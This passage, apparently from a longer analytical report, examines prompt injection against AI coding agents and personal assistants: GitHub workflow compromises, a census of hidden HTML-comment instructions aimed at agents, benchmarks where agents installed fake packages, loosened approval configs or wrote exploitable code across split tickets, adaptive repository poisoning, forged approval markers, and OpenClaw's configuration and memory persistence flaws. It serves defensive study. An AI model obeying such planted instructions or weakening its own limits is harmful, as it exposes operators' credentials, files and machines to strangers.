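An earlier campaign used both methods. On 1 March 2026, an alert on Openwall (2026) warned that an automated attacker called hackerbot-claw was searching public repositories for insecure workflows and had compromised several prominent projects. Upwind's *hackerbot-claw Operation Review* lists five targets. The attacker ran code on four through ordinary workflow flaws and stole a token from one of these. On the fifth, it altered a file of instructions for an AI reviewer. Upwind rates code execution there as only possible and reports no stolen token.

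An attacker who wants credentials may not need to go through a model, because many repositories also have ordinary workflow flaws. UT Austin RSOC's *A free GitHub account was all it took* reports that Novee Security scanned about 30,000 important repositories and found more than 300, or about 1%, with workflows that an outsider could exploit from a free account.

The main difference is that a programmer can fix shell injection completely by passing the title to the script as a variable, as Sepanski's version of Symphony does. No equivalent fix exists for an agent that has to read the title. A shell command also has to fit the exact script around it, and if it doesn't, it fails the same way every time, whereas an instruction to a model can be ordinary English, as in GitLost, and may succeed after rewording if it fails at first.

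Both kinds of injection give an attacker the same access, because that access depends on the job's secrets and permissions. If a project keeps its publishing tokens out of every job that strangers can start, and separates those jobs from the ones that publish, neither kind of injection can steal the tokens directly. Cline had kept its tokens out of the triage job but had not fully separated that job from the publishing job, since the two shared a cache.

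### Who should warn the users?

Anthropic, Google and GitHub all paid bounties for the Comment and Control findings. Lyons (2026) reported in *Agents hooked into GitHub can steal creds* that none of them published an advisory or assigned a CVE number, the public identifier that people and scanning tools use to track a flaw. Guan told her this was a problem because some users were still "pinned to a vulnerable version". Pinning means naming the exact version of an action that a workflow should run. It is a sensible precaution because it stops compromised updates from reaching the project automatically, but it also blocks fixes, so a project that has pinned its version depends on someone announcing that the version is unsafe.

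The opposing view is that many of these findings are known limitations of language models or results of an operator's settings, not flaws in the product. This view has some merit. A CVE entry normally lists the affected versions and the one that fixes the problem, but no version of a model is immune to prompt injection, so an entry for every successful injection would give operators little they could act on. The Cline case also fits the argument about settings, because Anthropic's guide reserves open access for workflows with extremely limited permissions, and Cline combined it with shell access.

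The argument works less well for the other cases. Microsoft found a gap in a particular tool, which was fixed in a specific version of Claude Code. RoguePilot exploited a file restriction that failed to check links. Both are conventional software faults, although an attacker had to mislead a model to reach them. What counts as a fault rather than a setting can also change. HackerOne's bot first classed Tenable's report as a configuration issue, but a flaw of that kind now has a CVE number.

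Vendors have also had trouble choosing safe settings. In August 2026, The Hacker News' *Claude Code and Gemini CLI Flaws* reported that an issue from an account with no privileges was enough to run code in the workflows of Anthropic's and Google's own coding-agent repositories. Whether the product or the settings were to blame, these companies had built the agents they were running. A small project that copies a vendor's example is unlikely to do better without a warning.

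A reasonable test for whether a vendor should publish an advisory is whether users have to do anything. A vendor that runs a service itself, as GitHub does with Codespaces, can fix it for everyone at once, so an advisory mainly serves the public record. When operators have to install a new version or change a setting, a silent fix leaves some of them exposed. This applies to dangerous settings as much as to faults in the code. Vendors could meet Guan's objection by publishing notices in these cases even when they dispute that the product was at fault. Some operators would still not act on the warnings. Cline, for example, had a specific report of its own flaw for 39 days before it removed the workflow.

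## How common are planted instructions, and how often do agents obey them?

Published incidents can't show how often outsiders plant instructions, because researchers mostly write about attacks that worked. To count planted instructions, Nakibly and Babo searched about 142.7 million public GitHub issues, pull requests and comments for text that addresses an AI agent but is invisible to a person viewing the page. They confirmed 2,281 cases in 435 repositories, or about 16 per million items. Only 43 of these cases were attacks.

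### Searching for concealment instead of wording

Searching GitHub for phrases that attackers use turns up mostly false alarms, partly because programmers discuss prompt injection there. Nakibly and Babo searched a month of GitHub activity for 3,721 such phrases. After they removed text from AI review tools and repository owners, 123 candidates remained, and 116 of those were false alarms. Of these, 53 contained ordinary English that happened to match, 29 were security reports or discussions that quoted attacks, and 12 were tests of software meant to detect or clean up hostile input. A phrase search also misses attacks that are worded differently or written in another language.

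They therefore looked for hidden text, regardless of its wording. In issues, pull requests and comments, this meant HTML comments, which GitHub never displays but most agents receive. About two-thirds of the items came from a crawl of every public issue and pull request created between June and September 2026. The rest came from GH Archive, a public record of GitHub activity that goes back further and includes comments. The archive has large gaps. In August 2026, it held only about 2% as many issues as the crawl.

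| Step | Items left |
|---|---|
| Searched | 142,716,078 |
| Contained hidden text, after removing routine machine markers | 4,902,477 |
| Flagged by a fast language model | 34,448 |
| Kept by a stronger model | 13,141 |
| Contained more than template text | 5,251 |
| Confirmed by hand | 2,281 |

The template check removed 7,890 items, or 60% of those the stronger model had kept, because all their hidden text came from the project, not the person who posted the item. Nakibly and Babo compared each hidden passage with every version of the project's templates since August 2025. Discarding all repeated text would have been easier, but it could also have removed attacks, because an attacker running a campaign repeats the same text.

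Human reviewers then checked all the remaining items. They confirmed 32 of the 1,019 that the stronger model had labelled as attacks. Of the rest, 830 did not count as findings, and 101 were instructions that projects had written for their own agents, which resemble attacks because of their commanding tone. The model had also put 11 real attacks in a milder category.

### What people hide from readers and show to agents

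| Use of the hidden text | Findings | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinating a project's own agents | 1,519 | 67% |
| Steering what an agent writes | 374 | 16% |
| Restricting or exposing agents | 345 | 15% |
| Attacking someone else's agent | 43 | 2% |

Nineteen of the attacks were meant to steal secrets, such as the GitHub token of the job running the agent. Sixteen were meant to get the agent to do work for the attacker. Eleven of those came from one account, which filed the same bait issue in its own repositories. The issue instructed any agent that worked on it to promote the account's other projects. The last eight attacks were meant to forge an agent's verdict, for example by telling a triage bot that an issue had already passed review.

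Of the 43 attacks, 39 were in issues and four in pull requests. Nakibly and Babo also checked the READMEs of the two million most popular repositories and found only four with attacks, which contained two texts that each appeared twice. This fits their expectation that attackers would favour issues and pull requests over READMEs.

The 345 defensive texts are mostly for managing the agents that contributors use. More than half of those in the crawl contained an instruction to leave part of a pull request for a person to fill in, often so that a human would vouch for the testing. About a third contained a request for agents to identify themselves. Only 4% were traps, such as a request to add robot emojis to a title, which would show maintainers that a machine wrote the contribution. Three organisations wrote 69% of the defensive texts in the crawl, so the practice is not yet common.

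About 40% of the 374 steering texts set the language, tone or format of a team's AI reviewer. Forty-three asked for reviews in Japanese. Another 11%, approximately, were plans that the writer addressed to an AI and hid from human reviewers. These look harmless in intent, but they get teams used to people and agents reading different versions of the same pull request.

### Coordination markers that anyone can type

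In the largest group, which covers 178 projects, agents and maintainers use hidden comments as a shared notepad. Nakibly and Babo had no category for this use when they began. In one project, an agent that wants a task posts a hidden claim with its name and the time, waits eight seconds and reads the thread again. The agent with the first claim gets the task. In another project, a script reads a hidden marker to decide which agent gets an issue.

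Between June and September 2026, the rate of these markers rose fivefold, from 1.9 to 10.1 per million new issues and pull requests. The number of projects in the crawl that used them rose from 11 to 69, so the increase came partly from more projects using them, although the five largest still account for 56% of the markers. The true volume is probably much higher, because almost half of the markers Nakibly and Babo found were in comments, which they could see only through the incomplete archive.

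Project insiders wrote 94% of the markers, and the projects' own bots wrote another 3%. But the markers are plain text in a public thread, so anyone who can comment can type one. In 10 projects, Nakibly and Babo found 47 markers that record an approval, a change that is ready to merge or a bypassed check. A forged marker of this kind could matter more than an ordinary injection, because a program that acts on such markers only has to find text in the right format, while an ordinary injection has to get a model to follow it.

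Nakibly and Babo didn't check whether the programs that read these 47 markers verify who wrote them, which determines whether a forged marker would work. They saw no attack that copied a marker a project actually uses. The nearest case was a false note to a Microsoft project's triage bot, in a format the attacker made up.

### How many attacks should a project expect?

Forty-three attacks in 142.7 million items is about one in 3.3 million, which suggests that hidden attacks are very unlikely for a typical project. But attackers strongly prefer certain targets. Nineteen of the attacks were on repositories belonging to Microsoft, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, GitHub or the software company Elastic. Google's Gemini CLI repository received four attacks between March and August 2026. Nine attacks named the target agent's real tools or output fields, which means the attacker had read the project's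 workflow files first. A maintainer of a well-known project with a public triage bot should expect a far higher rate than the average.

The figure is also a lower bound, because Nakibly and Babo counted only hidden text. They would have missed instructions in an issue's visible title or body, such as the plausible request in GitLost and the kind of title that probably let the intruder into Cline. They didn't look at commit messages, source code or agent instruction files, and they left out declared security tests and shell commands aimed at ordinary workflow scripts. Human reviewers never saw any attack that the models wrongly dismissed.

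Attacks this rare make AttnLocate's false-alarm problem far worse. A detector that wrongly flagged only 1% of harmless items would raise about 1.4 million false alarms across the data set, or roughly 33,000 for each of the 43 attacks.

Most of the old attacks were also still online on 10 November 2026, 34 of the 43 with their hidden text intact. Seven of the eight deletions were in the bait account's own repositories, and only one target project had removed an attack. Maintainers had closed some of the issues, but closing an issue doesn't delete its text. If the labelling bot searches old issues for similar crashes, it can still pick up an instruction planted months earlier.

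Blocking new accounts would have stopped few of these attackers. Among the accounts that still existed, the median age at the time of the attack was 2.8 years. Some accounts may have belonged to security researchers, since six attacks sent data to services that researchers like to use to prove that a test worked. Nakibly and Babo still counted these as attacks because such a service can receive a real secret.

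### Replaying the 43 attacks

To test whether the attacks could work, Nakibly and Babo tried each one on five models. They gave every model a short prompt for the role the attacker had in mind, such as issue labeller or code reviewer, and four dummy tools for running commands, reading files, adding labels and posting comments. The tools recorded the calls in the model's first response but did not execute them.

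GPT-5.6 Luna, the smallest and fastest of the five, carried out 8 of the 43 attacks, or 19%, one of them only in part. GPT-5.6 Terra and three Claude models carried out none. Luna obeyed four of the eight attacks that tried to forge a verdict and four of the 19 that tried to steal secrets. The forgeries may have succeeded more often because adding labels is a labelling bot's normal work. Small models cost less, so operators have a reason to choose one for a bot that runs on every new issue.

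The Claude models often resisted by not answering. Opus 5.5 gave no answer to 22 of the 43 items, and Sonnet 5.5 gave none to 16. The attacker gains nothing from this, but it also leaves the maintainers without a label. Someone who only wanted to keep the bot from handling a report could plant an attack they expected the model to refuse.

Zero successes in 43 attempts is a good result, but it is compatible with a true success rate of several percent. If the attacks were a random sample and each had the same chance p of success, the chance of seeing none succeed would be (1 − p)⁴³, which stays above 5% until p reaches about 7%. The sample is even weaker evidence of how well an attacker who tests and rewrites a message would do. Each model also had only one response, so an attack that needed several steps could not finish, and the prompts only approximated those of the real projects.

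Each model also saw every item with the HTML comments removed, and no attack succeeded. This was nearly certain in advance, because all 43 attacks were in HTML comments, and Nakibly and Babo counted an action as obedience only if the same model did not take it when the comments were removed. The test confirms that GitHub's filter, which removes such comments before Copilot reads an issue, would have stopped these attacks. It can't show how the models would have responded to attacks in visible text.

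### Attacks that look like part of the job

*IssueTrojanBench* (Singh, Yang and Chen, 2026) tested three coding agents, Codex Desktop, Cursor and Claude Code, on 696 malicious versions of six ordinary issues from two Python projects. The agents ran on GPT-5.3 Codex, GPT-5.4 or Claude Sonnet 4.6, in six combinations of agent and model. They carried out the malicious request in 66.5% of runs (2,776 of 4,176, according to Promptfoo's *Malicious GitHub Issue Injection Against Coding Agents*).

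The rates varied widely with what the issue asked for. A summary on Daniel Vaughan's website about Codex, also called *IssueTrojanBench*, gives these figures:

| What the malicious issue asked for | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Install a fake package made to resemble a real library | 96.6% |
| Change a configuration file so the agent needs fewer approvals | 84.7% |
| Create a hidden script that runs repeatedly and contacts the attacker | 59.8% |
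| Write a script that starts 10,000 or more threads and overloads the machine | 24.9% |

Programmers install packages all the time, and many bug reports name one that the reader needs to reproduce the problem. A request to install a fake package therefore looks ordinary to an agent, which can't recognise the attack from the wording and would have to know that the package is fake. By contrast, a script that starts 10,000 threads is suspicious whoever asks for it.

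The configuration attack can have effects after the run ends, because files such as CLAUDE.md hold a project's standing instructions to its agents. An outsider who gets an agent to rewrite one of these files can influence later sessions unrelated to the original issue. This gives someone who files a bug report something like the power that Symphony reserves for people who can change WORKFLOW.md.

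Most of the attacks in the census looked different. The attacker typically posed as the system or the maintainers, said the agent's task had changed, and asked for something unrelated to the visible bug report, such as the job's credentials. A model can detect the false claim of authority and the odd request without knowing anything about the project. An attacker whose request passes as ordinary work doesn't need to claim authority, because the user has already supplied that authority by telling the agent to fix the issue. The Model Spec's rules on delegation imply that the agent then has to decide which of the stranger's steps the user meant to include.

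One attack in the census came close to this style. The owner of a small game bot had a coding agent build features that players requested, and one player's request included a secret bonus for that player and an instruction to keep it hidden during review. The attack failed against all five models in the replay. The instruction to hide the bonus may have made the attack easier to detect.

### Hidden and visible requests

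Singh and colleagues delivered their attacks by six routes: the issue's text, a comment, a PDF, a linked website, a comment in the source code and the text description of an image. The success rate was 16.7% for image descriptions and 72.2% for each of the other five routes. According to the summary on Vaughan's website, the 72.2% rate held whether the instruction was plainly visible or hidden in an HTML comment or in white text on a white background. Translating the instruction, moving it or changing its capitalization made no measurable difference either.

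This is to be expected, because the model receives the raw text, in which an HTML comment is just a sentence with a few extra symbols around it. Hiding an instruction helps an attacker only if someone who could stop the agent reads the issue first, and nobody does so before the labelling bot runs.

Removing hidden text is therefore worth doing, but its benefit is limited. It ensures that the maintainer and the agent read the same document, which helps when the maintainer approves each run and would recognise an attack. But an attacker can instead put the instruction in the visible text and make it sound like a normal step. If the text says that a crash appears only with a certain package installed, the maintainer may well approve the run.

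Filtering also has a drawback, because it deletes the coordination markers, reviewer settings and defensive notices that make up 98% of what Nakibly and Babo found. They recommend filtering by author, so that a project keeps its own hidden text and removes hidden text from outsiders. This would also stop outsiders from forging hidden markers, but it would not remove their visible requests.

### How far the benchmark can be trusted

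The 4,176 runs provide much less independent evidence than 4,176 separate tests would. If translating or moving an instruction never changes the outcome, the altered versions mostly repeat the same test. Promptfoo points out that all the runs derive from six original issues, two repositories and one wording of the developer's request, and warns against using the results to rank vendors or estimate a rate for real issues. The exact 66.5% figure matters less than the large differences between the kinds of request.

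The choice of model also made a large difference. GPT-5.3 Codex obeyed 84.8% of the attacks, GPT-5.4 73.6% and Sonnet 4.6 41.1%. Sonnet blocked every hidden script and every attempt to overload the machine but let through most of the package and configuration requests. Sonnet scored the same in Cursor and Claude Code, and GPT-5.3 Codex scored the same in Cursor and Codex Desktop.

Of the 1,400 runs in which an attack failed, the model refused outright in 82.9%. In the other 17.1%, it treated the source, usually an image description, as untrustworthy. The agent programs' own protections stopped none of these attacks. *IssueTrojanBench* (2026), a later article on the same website, reports that marking outside text as data failed to stop the attacks in every configuration tested.

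Hyrax's *66.5% Bypass Rate* (2026) argues that scanning the agent's changes before anyone merges them would catch all four kinds of attack. Hyrax sells such scans. A scan could catch a changed configuration file, but a malicious package can run its code as soon as the agent installs it, before there is anything to merge.

*Beyond the Payload* (2026), a separate experiment, found much lower success rates and that the agent program had a larger effect on them. It planted instructions in a project's own files and varied what the user asked the agent to do. The table shows the success rates for the standard wording of three requests.

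| User's request | Codex, GPT-5.4 | OpenCode, GPT-5.4 | Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepare the environment | 31.0% | 17.1% | 5.6% |
| Run the tests | 51.3% | 11.8% | 12.5% |
| Fix a bug | 5.0% | 0.0% | 2.6% |

When the user asked for the tests to be run, the attack succeeded more than four times as often in Codex as in OpenCode, another coding agent that used the same model here. So the agent program can matter, even though it made no difference in Singh and colleagues' tests. The user's request mattered at least as much. An instruction in a test file rarely worked when the user wanted a bug fixed, but in Codex it worked about half the time when the user wanted the tests run. This fits the idea that a planted step succeeds when it resembles the user's task, though the two experiments differ in too many ways to test that idea directly.

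Spreading the harm over several requests makes it even harder to recognise. *MOSAIC-Bench* (Steinberg and Gal, 2026) divided the creation of a security hole into routine tickets, each harmless on its own. Nine coding agents completed the series and produced exploitable code 53–86% of the time, with only two refusals in total. Four leading Claude and Codex agents produced the vulnerable code in 0–20.4% of cases when asked for it directly. Claude mostly refused, and Codex mostly wrote a safer version. An outsider would need an agent to accept several tickets in a row. This is difficult where maintainers pick the issues, but easy for anyone who can create tasks on a board like Symphony's.

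### Why the two studies differ so much

When the 43 attacks in the census were replayed against the five models, they succeeded in 8 of 215 attempts, or just under 4%, compared with 66.5% in IssueTrojanBench. The style of the attacks probably explains part of the gap, since most real attackers announced an override while Singh and colleagues imitated normal work, but the tests also differed in other ways. The replay used newer models. Many of its agents only had to label an issue, whereas the benchmark's agents had to resolve one, which makes it easier for a stranger's instructions to look relevant. The benchmark also let agents continue working, while the replay stopped after one response.

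To separate these causes, someone could rewrite the 43 attacks as plausible steps in a bug report, keep each attacker's goal, and run both versions on the same models with the same task. If both versions succeeded at similar rates, the difference between the studies would come mainly from the models and tasks. Until someone does this, the failure of crude attacks against four recent models is weak evidence that those models would resist careful ones.

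The low number of attacks is also weak evidence that any one project is safe. It reflects how many people have tried so far and which projects they targeted, and a better-written attack takes little more effort than a crude one. The census is most useful to operators for setting priorities. It suggests that a small private project with no public input faces little risk from hidden text on GitHub today, while a prominent project whose bot reads every new issue should assume that someone will try an attack.

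## What can go wrong when a single operator controls the agent?

Strangers could reach the agents in the GitHub cases because public projects accept reports from anyone. An agent that works for one person, on their own computer, looks safer because nobody else can give it orders. OpenClaw, the agent that the intruder's version of Cline installed, is mainly meant for this kind of use. It is an open-source program that connects a language model to its operator's chat apps, files and command line, so the operator can message it from a phone to have it do tasks on a computer at home.

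### OpenClaw's trust model

OpenClaw's central program, the gateway, receives messages, passes them to agents and applies the rules on which tools they may use. Under OpenClaw's *Security trust model*, each gateway has one trust boundary, which contains either a single operator or a team whose members trust each other. The developers don't support sharing a gateway among people who might act against one another, and tell them to run separate gateways, ideally under separate accounts or on separate machines.

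Everyone who can message an agent shares its authority to use its tools. Unlike GitLab's composite identity, OpenClaw doesn't limit a run to what the sender could have done alone. Anyone who can change the gateway's configuration also counts as a trusted operator. By default, the agent can run commands on the operator's computer without asking for approval, which the developers describe as a deliberate choice for a trusted single operator.

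According to the developers, most failures happen because "someone messaged the bot and the bot did what they asked." They put their defences in this order:

1. **Identity:** decide who can talk to the agent.
2. **Scope:** decide where it can act, including which groups, tools and devices it can use.
3. **Model:** assume that someone can manipulate the model, and limit the damage this can do.

It makes sense to check the sender's account before passing a message to the model, because the wording of the message doesn't affect the result. If a stranger fails the check, their text never reaches the model.

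### Pairing and allowlists

OpenClaw's default identity check for direct messages is pairing. An unknown sender receives a short code, and the agent ignores their message until the operator approves the code. Codes expire after an hour, and by default each chat app can have three pending requests. The operator can instead use an allowlist, which blocks everyone who isn't on it, or turn direct messages off. The operator has to add a wildcard to the allowlist to open the agent to everyone, so this is unlikely to happen by accident. In group chats, OpenClaw checks its allowlists first and then whether the message mentions the agent.

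These controls check which account sent a message, so a thief with the operator's unlocked phone would pass. The developers also classify as dangerous settings that identify senders by name. A name can be easy to imitate, like the "[bot]" suffix on GitHub.

Pairing and allowlists also control only who can trigger the agent. OpenClaw separately handles the other text that comes with a message, such as a quoted reply or earlier messages in a thread. By default, the agent receives this text no matter who wrote it, but the operator can restrict it to text written by people on the allowlist.

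### What having one operator removes

Suppose a photographer runs OpenClaw on her laptop and is the only person who can message it. The agent never has to choose between two users' requests, and it can't reveal one user's files to another. A company whose staff share an agent has to decide which information each person may ask it for. She doesn't need to set up such rights, because she is already allowed to do everything the agent can do on her laptop.

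### What outside authors can still reach

Each morning, the photographer asks the agent to summarise her new email. She is the only person on the allowlist, but anyone who knows her address can write text the agent reads, so they are all in the agent's trust domain. The identity check passes because the request came from her. The agent then reads a stranger's email while it can run commands, open her files and send messages in her name.

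OpenClaw's developers warn that even if only the operator can message the agent, an injection can arrive through search results, web pages, emails, attachments, or pasted logs and code. If the photographer sets the agent to start whenever an email arrives, a stranger can also decide when it runs. OpenClaw puts markers around outside content and removes text that imitates the tokens separating one speaker from another. But the developers describe guardrails in the system prompt as "soft guidance only" and rely on tool rules, approvals, sandboxes and allowlists for firm limits.

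*Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (2026) points out that OpenClaw also violates the Agents Rule of Two by design. An operator could comply by removing the agent's email, its access to private files or its ability to send and change things, but losing any one of these makes a personal assistant much less useful.

An injection may do more harm on the photographer's laptop than on the labelling bot's temporary runner, where a careful maintainer can limit the token's permissions to issues. The laptop holds her private files and saved passwords, and no colleague is watching what the agent does.

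### A repository that looked clean

A programmer who works alone faces the same problem when a coding agent opens someone else's repository. Hall and Engelbrecht (2026) demonstrated this in *Clone This Repo and I Own Your Machine* for 0DIN, Mozilla's network for AI security research. They gave Claude Code a newly copied project and asked it to get the project running.

The repository had ordinary setup instructions and a software package that would not work until someone initialised it. Claude Code tried the package, got an error message naming the initialisation command, and ran it. The command started a script that fetched a value from an internet record the attacker controlled and executed it. This gave the attacker a command line on the developer's machine with the developer's permissions, including access to any keys and tokens stored in the environment.

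Hall and Engelbrecht say the repository contained no malicious code and that no scanner would catch the attack. This is slightly too strong, because the script visibly ran whatever it downloaded, which a scanner could flag. But some legitimate installers do the same, so the scanner would also flag harmless projects.

The attack depended on the agent's permission to run commands and use the network. Nothing in the repository claimed special authority, and every step looked like part of the job, much like the fake packages in IssueTrojanBench. A person following the same instructions could have fallen for it too, but the agent followed the suggestion in the error message without anyone considering it first. The demonstration shows that the attack is possible, but Hall and Engelbrecht don't give a success rate.

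They recommend that agents show everything a setup command will run, including the contents of scripts and anything those scripts download. This would help more than asking the developer to approve the initialisation command, which looks routine. But the attacker can change the downloaded value at any time, so the display protects the developer only if the agent runs the copy it showed. Claude Code Action had the same problem with edited issues.

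### Repositories built to deceive a particular agent

Yang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Trojan Horse*, measured how often a poisoned repository can work when the attacker adapts it to the agent. They collected 136 public repositories in nine programming languages, had a language model write realistic tasks for them, and built a system that poisons repositories automatically:

1. The target agent does the task in the clean repository, and the system works out which code the agent's commands reach.
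2. A second agent ranks these places by how suspicious they look, and the system chooses the least suspicious.
3. The system plants harmful code there under several disguises and runs the target agent again. If every disguise fails, it uses the agent's recorded reasoning to write better ones.

An attack counted as a success only if an automatic check confirmed the harmful effect. The table shows how often the system succeeded with at least one version. Each figure for a single type of harm comes from 31 to 34 repositories.

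| Agent and model | Send out data | Delete files | Alter security values | Plant a backdoor | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's agent, V4-Flash | 76% | 44% | 85% | 94% | 75.0% |
| Codex, GPT-5.6 Luna | 45% | 85% | 65% | 97% | 73.1% |
| Claude Code, Opus 4.8 | 41% | 44% | 74% | 100% | 64.7% |
| OpenClaw, GLM-5.2 | 61% | 45% | 94% | 91% | 73.8% |

With so few repositories, small differences between agents mean little. If the 41% for Claude Code came from a random sample, the true rate could plausibly be from about 25% to 58%.

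The high rates depend on repeated attempts. The system ran 3,855 trials to produce 384 successful repositories, or about one in ten. For comparison, Yang and colleagues planted code in a random place, using one disguise and without studying the agent. Against DeepSeek's agent, this method sent out data in only 2.9% of cases and never deleted files.

A real attacker can practise in the same way before publishing a repository. The attacker also has to guess what the user will ask for, but many people who download a project want to install it or run its tests. The 71.6% average across the four agents is therefore a reasonable estimate of a patient attacker's success rate when they guess the agent and the task correctly. It doesn't show how likely a random repository is to be poisoned.

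Yang and colleagues then replayed the 384 successful repositories on other agents. Attacks that deleted files still worked 63% of the time and those that sent out data 59%, compared with 44% for altered security values and 36% for backdoors. The average success rate changed by 22–31 points when they switched models within the same agent program, but by at most 9.1 points when they switched programs and kept the same model. *Beyond the Payload* found a larger effect from the agent program, but its attacks used planted instructions for the model to follow, while Yang and colleagues mostly disguised harmful code.

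OpenClaw's developers advise operators to use the strongest recent model, and the replay partly supports this. Under matched conditions, attacks succeeded about half as often against GLM-5.3 as against GLM-5.2, but DeepSeek's V4-Pro resisted them no better than the smaller V4-Flash. Of all 384 repositories, 25.5% worked against Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code and 63.5% against GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex. The system hadn't adapted any of the repositories to these two models, so an attacker who adapted them would probably succeed more often.

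### Instruction files in a repository

Many repositories also contain text written openly for agents, in the standing instruction files AGENTS.md and CLAUDE.md. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026) reports that 26.3% of popular, active repositories (6,006 of 22,854) had at least one of these files in the main folder.

*Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files* (2026) explains that an agent looks for AGENTS.md at the start of a session and keeps its contents in the prompt throughout, whereas it may never open the project's README. The file's author can therefore influence every session in that folder, whatever the user asks for. According to OpenAI's *Custom instructions with AGENTS.md*, Codex joins these files in order from the project's main folder down to the one where the user is working, and later files override earlier guidance. Someone who gets a file into a subfolder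 can thus override the maintainers' main instructions for work done there.

AGENTS.md has the same name, location and format whether it contains a principal's instructions, as in the user's own project, or an outside author's, as in a downloaded one. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) classes all text from the working directory as untrusted, including AGENTS.md, the README and comments in source code. The harness can then pass on useful facts, such as how to run the tests, without letting the file expand what the agent may do. But the user also can't grant the agent new powers through their own AGENTS.md and has to do so elsewhere.

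### Workspace-trust prompts

Several coding agents ask whether the user trusts the folder when they encounter an unfamiliar repository. According to Gemini CLI's *Trusted Folders*, the prompt in Google's agent lists what the project would add, such as custom commands, hooks (scripts that run at set moments) and MCP servers (programs that give an agent extra tools). If the user declines, the agent ignores the project's settings, doesn't connect to MCP servers and asks before each tool use. But the feature is off by default. Codex also ignores configuration, hooks and rules in an untrusted project's `.codex` folder, according to OpenAI's *Advanced Configuration*.

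The trust prompt combines the decision to let the agent work in a project's folder with the decision to let the project's authors configure the agent. A user who wants to try a project may agree only to the first. *TrustFall*, published by the security company Adversa AI in May 2026, reported that Claude Code, Gemini CLI, Cursor CLI and Copilot CLI could all start a repository's MCP servers as soon as the user accepted the prompt. These servers ran with the user's full rights, outside any sandbox. All four tools made trust the default answer, and only Gemini CLI named the servers.

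Anthropic declined the report on the grounds that accepting the prompt means consenting to the project's whole configuration. Adversa AI objected that users didn't know what they were accepting, because Claude Code's prompt no longer mentioned MCP servers. It didn't dispute where Anthropic had drawn the boundary. The objection is strong, because a user's consent is a poor basis for running programs the user has never heard of. A later guide from Anthropic describes a separate approval prompt for a project's MCP servers, although some sessions skip it.

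The prompt can also fail to appear. OSV's *Claude Code has a Workspace Trust Dialog Bypass via Repo-Controlled Settings File* (2026), an entry in a public database of software flaws, describes a version that read the repository's settings before deciding whether to show the prompt. A malicious repository could include a setting that made Claude Code skip it. Anthropic fixed this in version 2.1.53.

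Even when the prompt works, the user's answer can become out of date. Gemini CLI asks once per folder, so if a user trusts a project in January and downloads an update in June, the new configuration loads without another prompt. The prompt also would not have stopped the 0DIN attack if the developer had accepted it to get the project running.

### How one bad input becomes a lasting one

An injection usually stops affecting an agent when the session ends, but it can last much longer if the agent can change something that later sessions load. OpenClaw has a tool, also called `gateway`, that lets an agent change the program's configuration. The developers had protected sensitive settings with a hand-maintained list of those the agent couldn't change.

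The list fell behind as the developers added settings. *OpenClaw's gateway config mutation guard allowed unsafe model-driven config writes* (OSV, 2026; GHSA-cwj3-vqpp-pmxr) explains that a misled agent could change settings for running commands, connecting to networks, forwarding credentials and enforcing the operator's own policies. These changes could survive a restart. If a single email misled the photographer's agent into weakening a restriction, every later session would start with the weaker rule, even after she deleted the email.

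Version 2026.4.23 replaced the list of forbidden settings with a short list of permitted ones. A new setting is now protected unless a developer deliberately lets the agent change it. The developers rated the flaw high in severity even though only the owner's agent could use the tool, because under their security model the AI model "is not a trusted principal". The photographer may change any setting she likes, but a change her agent proposes isn't necessarily her decision, which is the same problem Hardy's compiler had.

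The fix is incomplete. The agent can still change some prompt and model settings, so it might be able to leave a lasting instruction or switch to a weaker model. Another tool creates scheduled jobs that continue after the chat ends. The developers advise operators to deny both tools to any agent that handles untrusted content. An agent with an unrestricted command line runs under the operator's account, so it could in principle edit the configuration file directly, and the new list would not apply to that edit.

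Attackers can also exploit the agent's memory. *Your Agent, Their Asset* (2026) tests attacks on OpenClaw that have two stages, usually in separate sessions. First, the attacker plants a false entry in the agent's memory or its profile of the user, or installs a skill (a file of instructions for a particular kind of task) with a hidden payload. Then an ordinary-looking request makes the agent act on the entry or payload. By then, a false claim about the operator's business habits that came from someone else's message looks like something the agent learned from the operator.

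Other products share OpenClaw's weakness. Willison's *The Summer of Johann* lists a 2025 flaw in GitHub Copilot that let an attacker run code by injecting text that led the agent to edit a configuration file. After an injection of this kind, the operator has to check the agent's settings, memory, skills and scheduled jobs as well as delete the original message.

### Is prompt injection alone a vulnerability?

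OpenClaw's developers usually take no action on a report of prompt injection unless the attacker also bypassed a policy, an authentication check or a sandbox. Their design already assumes that people can manipulate the model, so a report of manipulation alone doesn't identify a control that failed. The attack using the configuration flaw also began with a misled model, but under the same rule they rated the flaw high severity because the agent got past a guard they had promised would hold. The rule is a sensible way to sort bug reports, and it avoids part of the dispute over when vendors should publish advisories.

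The rule's weakness is that there may be no control to bypass. By default, OpenClaw's agent runs commands on the operator's machine without approval, and sandboxing is optional. If a stranger's email got the photographer's agent to send the stranger every file on her laptop, the stranger wouldn't have bypassed anything, so the developers could close the report without action. They couldn't blame an unsupported setup, because she is a single operator using a personal assistant to read her own email.

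The developers acknowledge that prompt injection is unsolved and that no setup is perfectly secure. Their default is also convenient, and people may stop reading approval requests if they get too many. But a default should suit operators who haven't studied the security guide, and this one leaves them to build the limits called for in the third step of the developers' own defence.

OpenClaw publishes a stricter configuration that turns off the command line, file access and automation. If the photographer used it for the agent that reads her email, and also stopped that agent from sending messages, an attacker could still distort the morning summary with a hostile email but would have no direct way to take her files.

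## What changes when people with different rights share one agent?

The photographer could already open everything on her laptop, but a company's shared assistant serves people with different rights. An employee is a principal when asking it for the holiday calendar, but an outside author when asking for a colleague's salary, because they have no right to direct the assistant to that information. Whether someone is a principal depends on the request as well as the person, so a list of who may message the assistant can't settle it.

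### A file that only finance may open

In this invented example, a company of 60 people has an assistant in its chat program. The assistant signs in to the company's file store with its own account, which can read every folder so that the assistant can help every department. One folder contains next year's pay budget, which only the five people in finance may open. Lena, who works in sales, asks the assistant for the budget to find out whether she can hire someone.

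If Lena tried to open the file herself, the file store would refuse. When the assistant opens it, the file store sees an account with permission and returns the contents. Whether Lena gets the budget then depends on which rights the assistant uses. If R(x) is the set of files that x may open, there are three main designs:

| Design | Files the assistant can use |
|---|---|
| Its own account | R(assistant) |
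| The requester's rights | R(assistant) ∩ R(Lena) |
| Rights common to the conversation | R(assistant) ∩ R(p), for every person p in the conversation |

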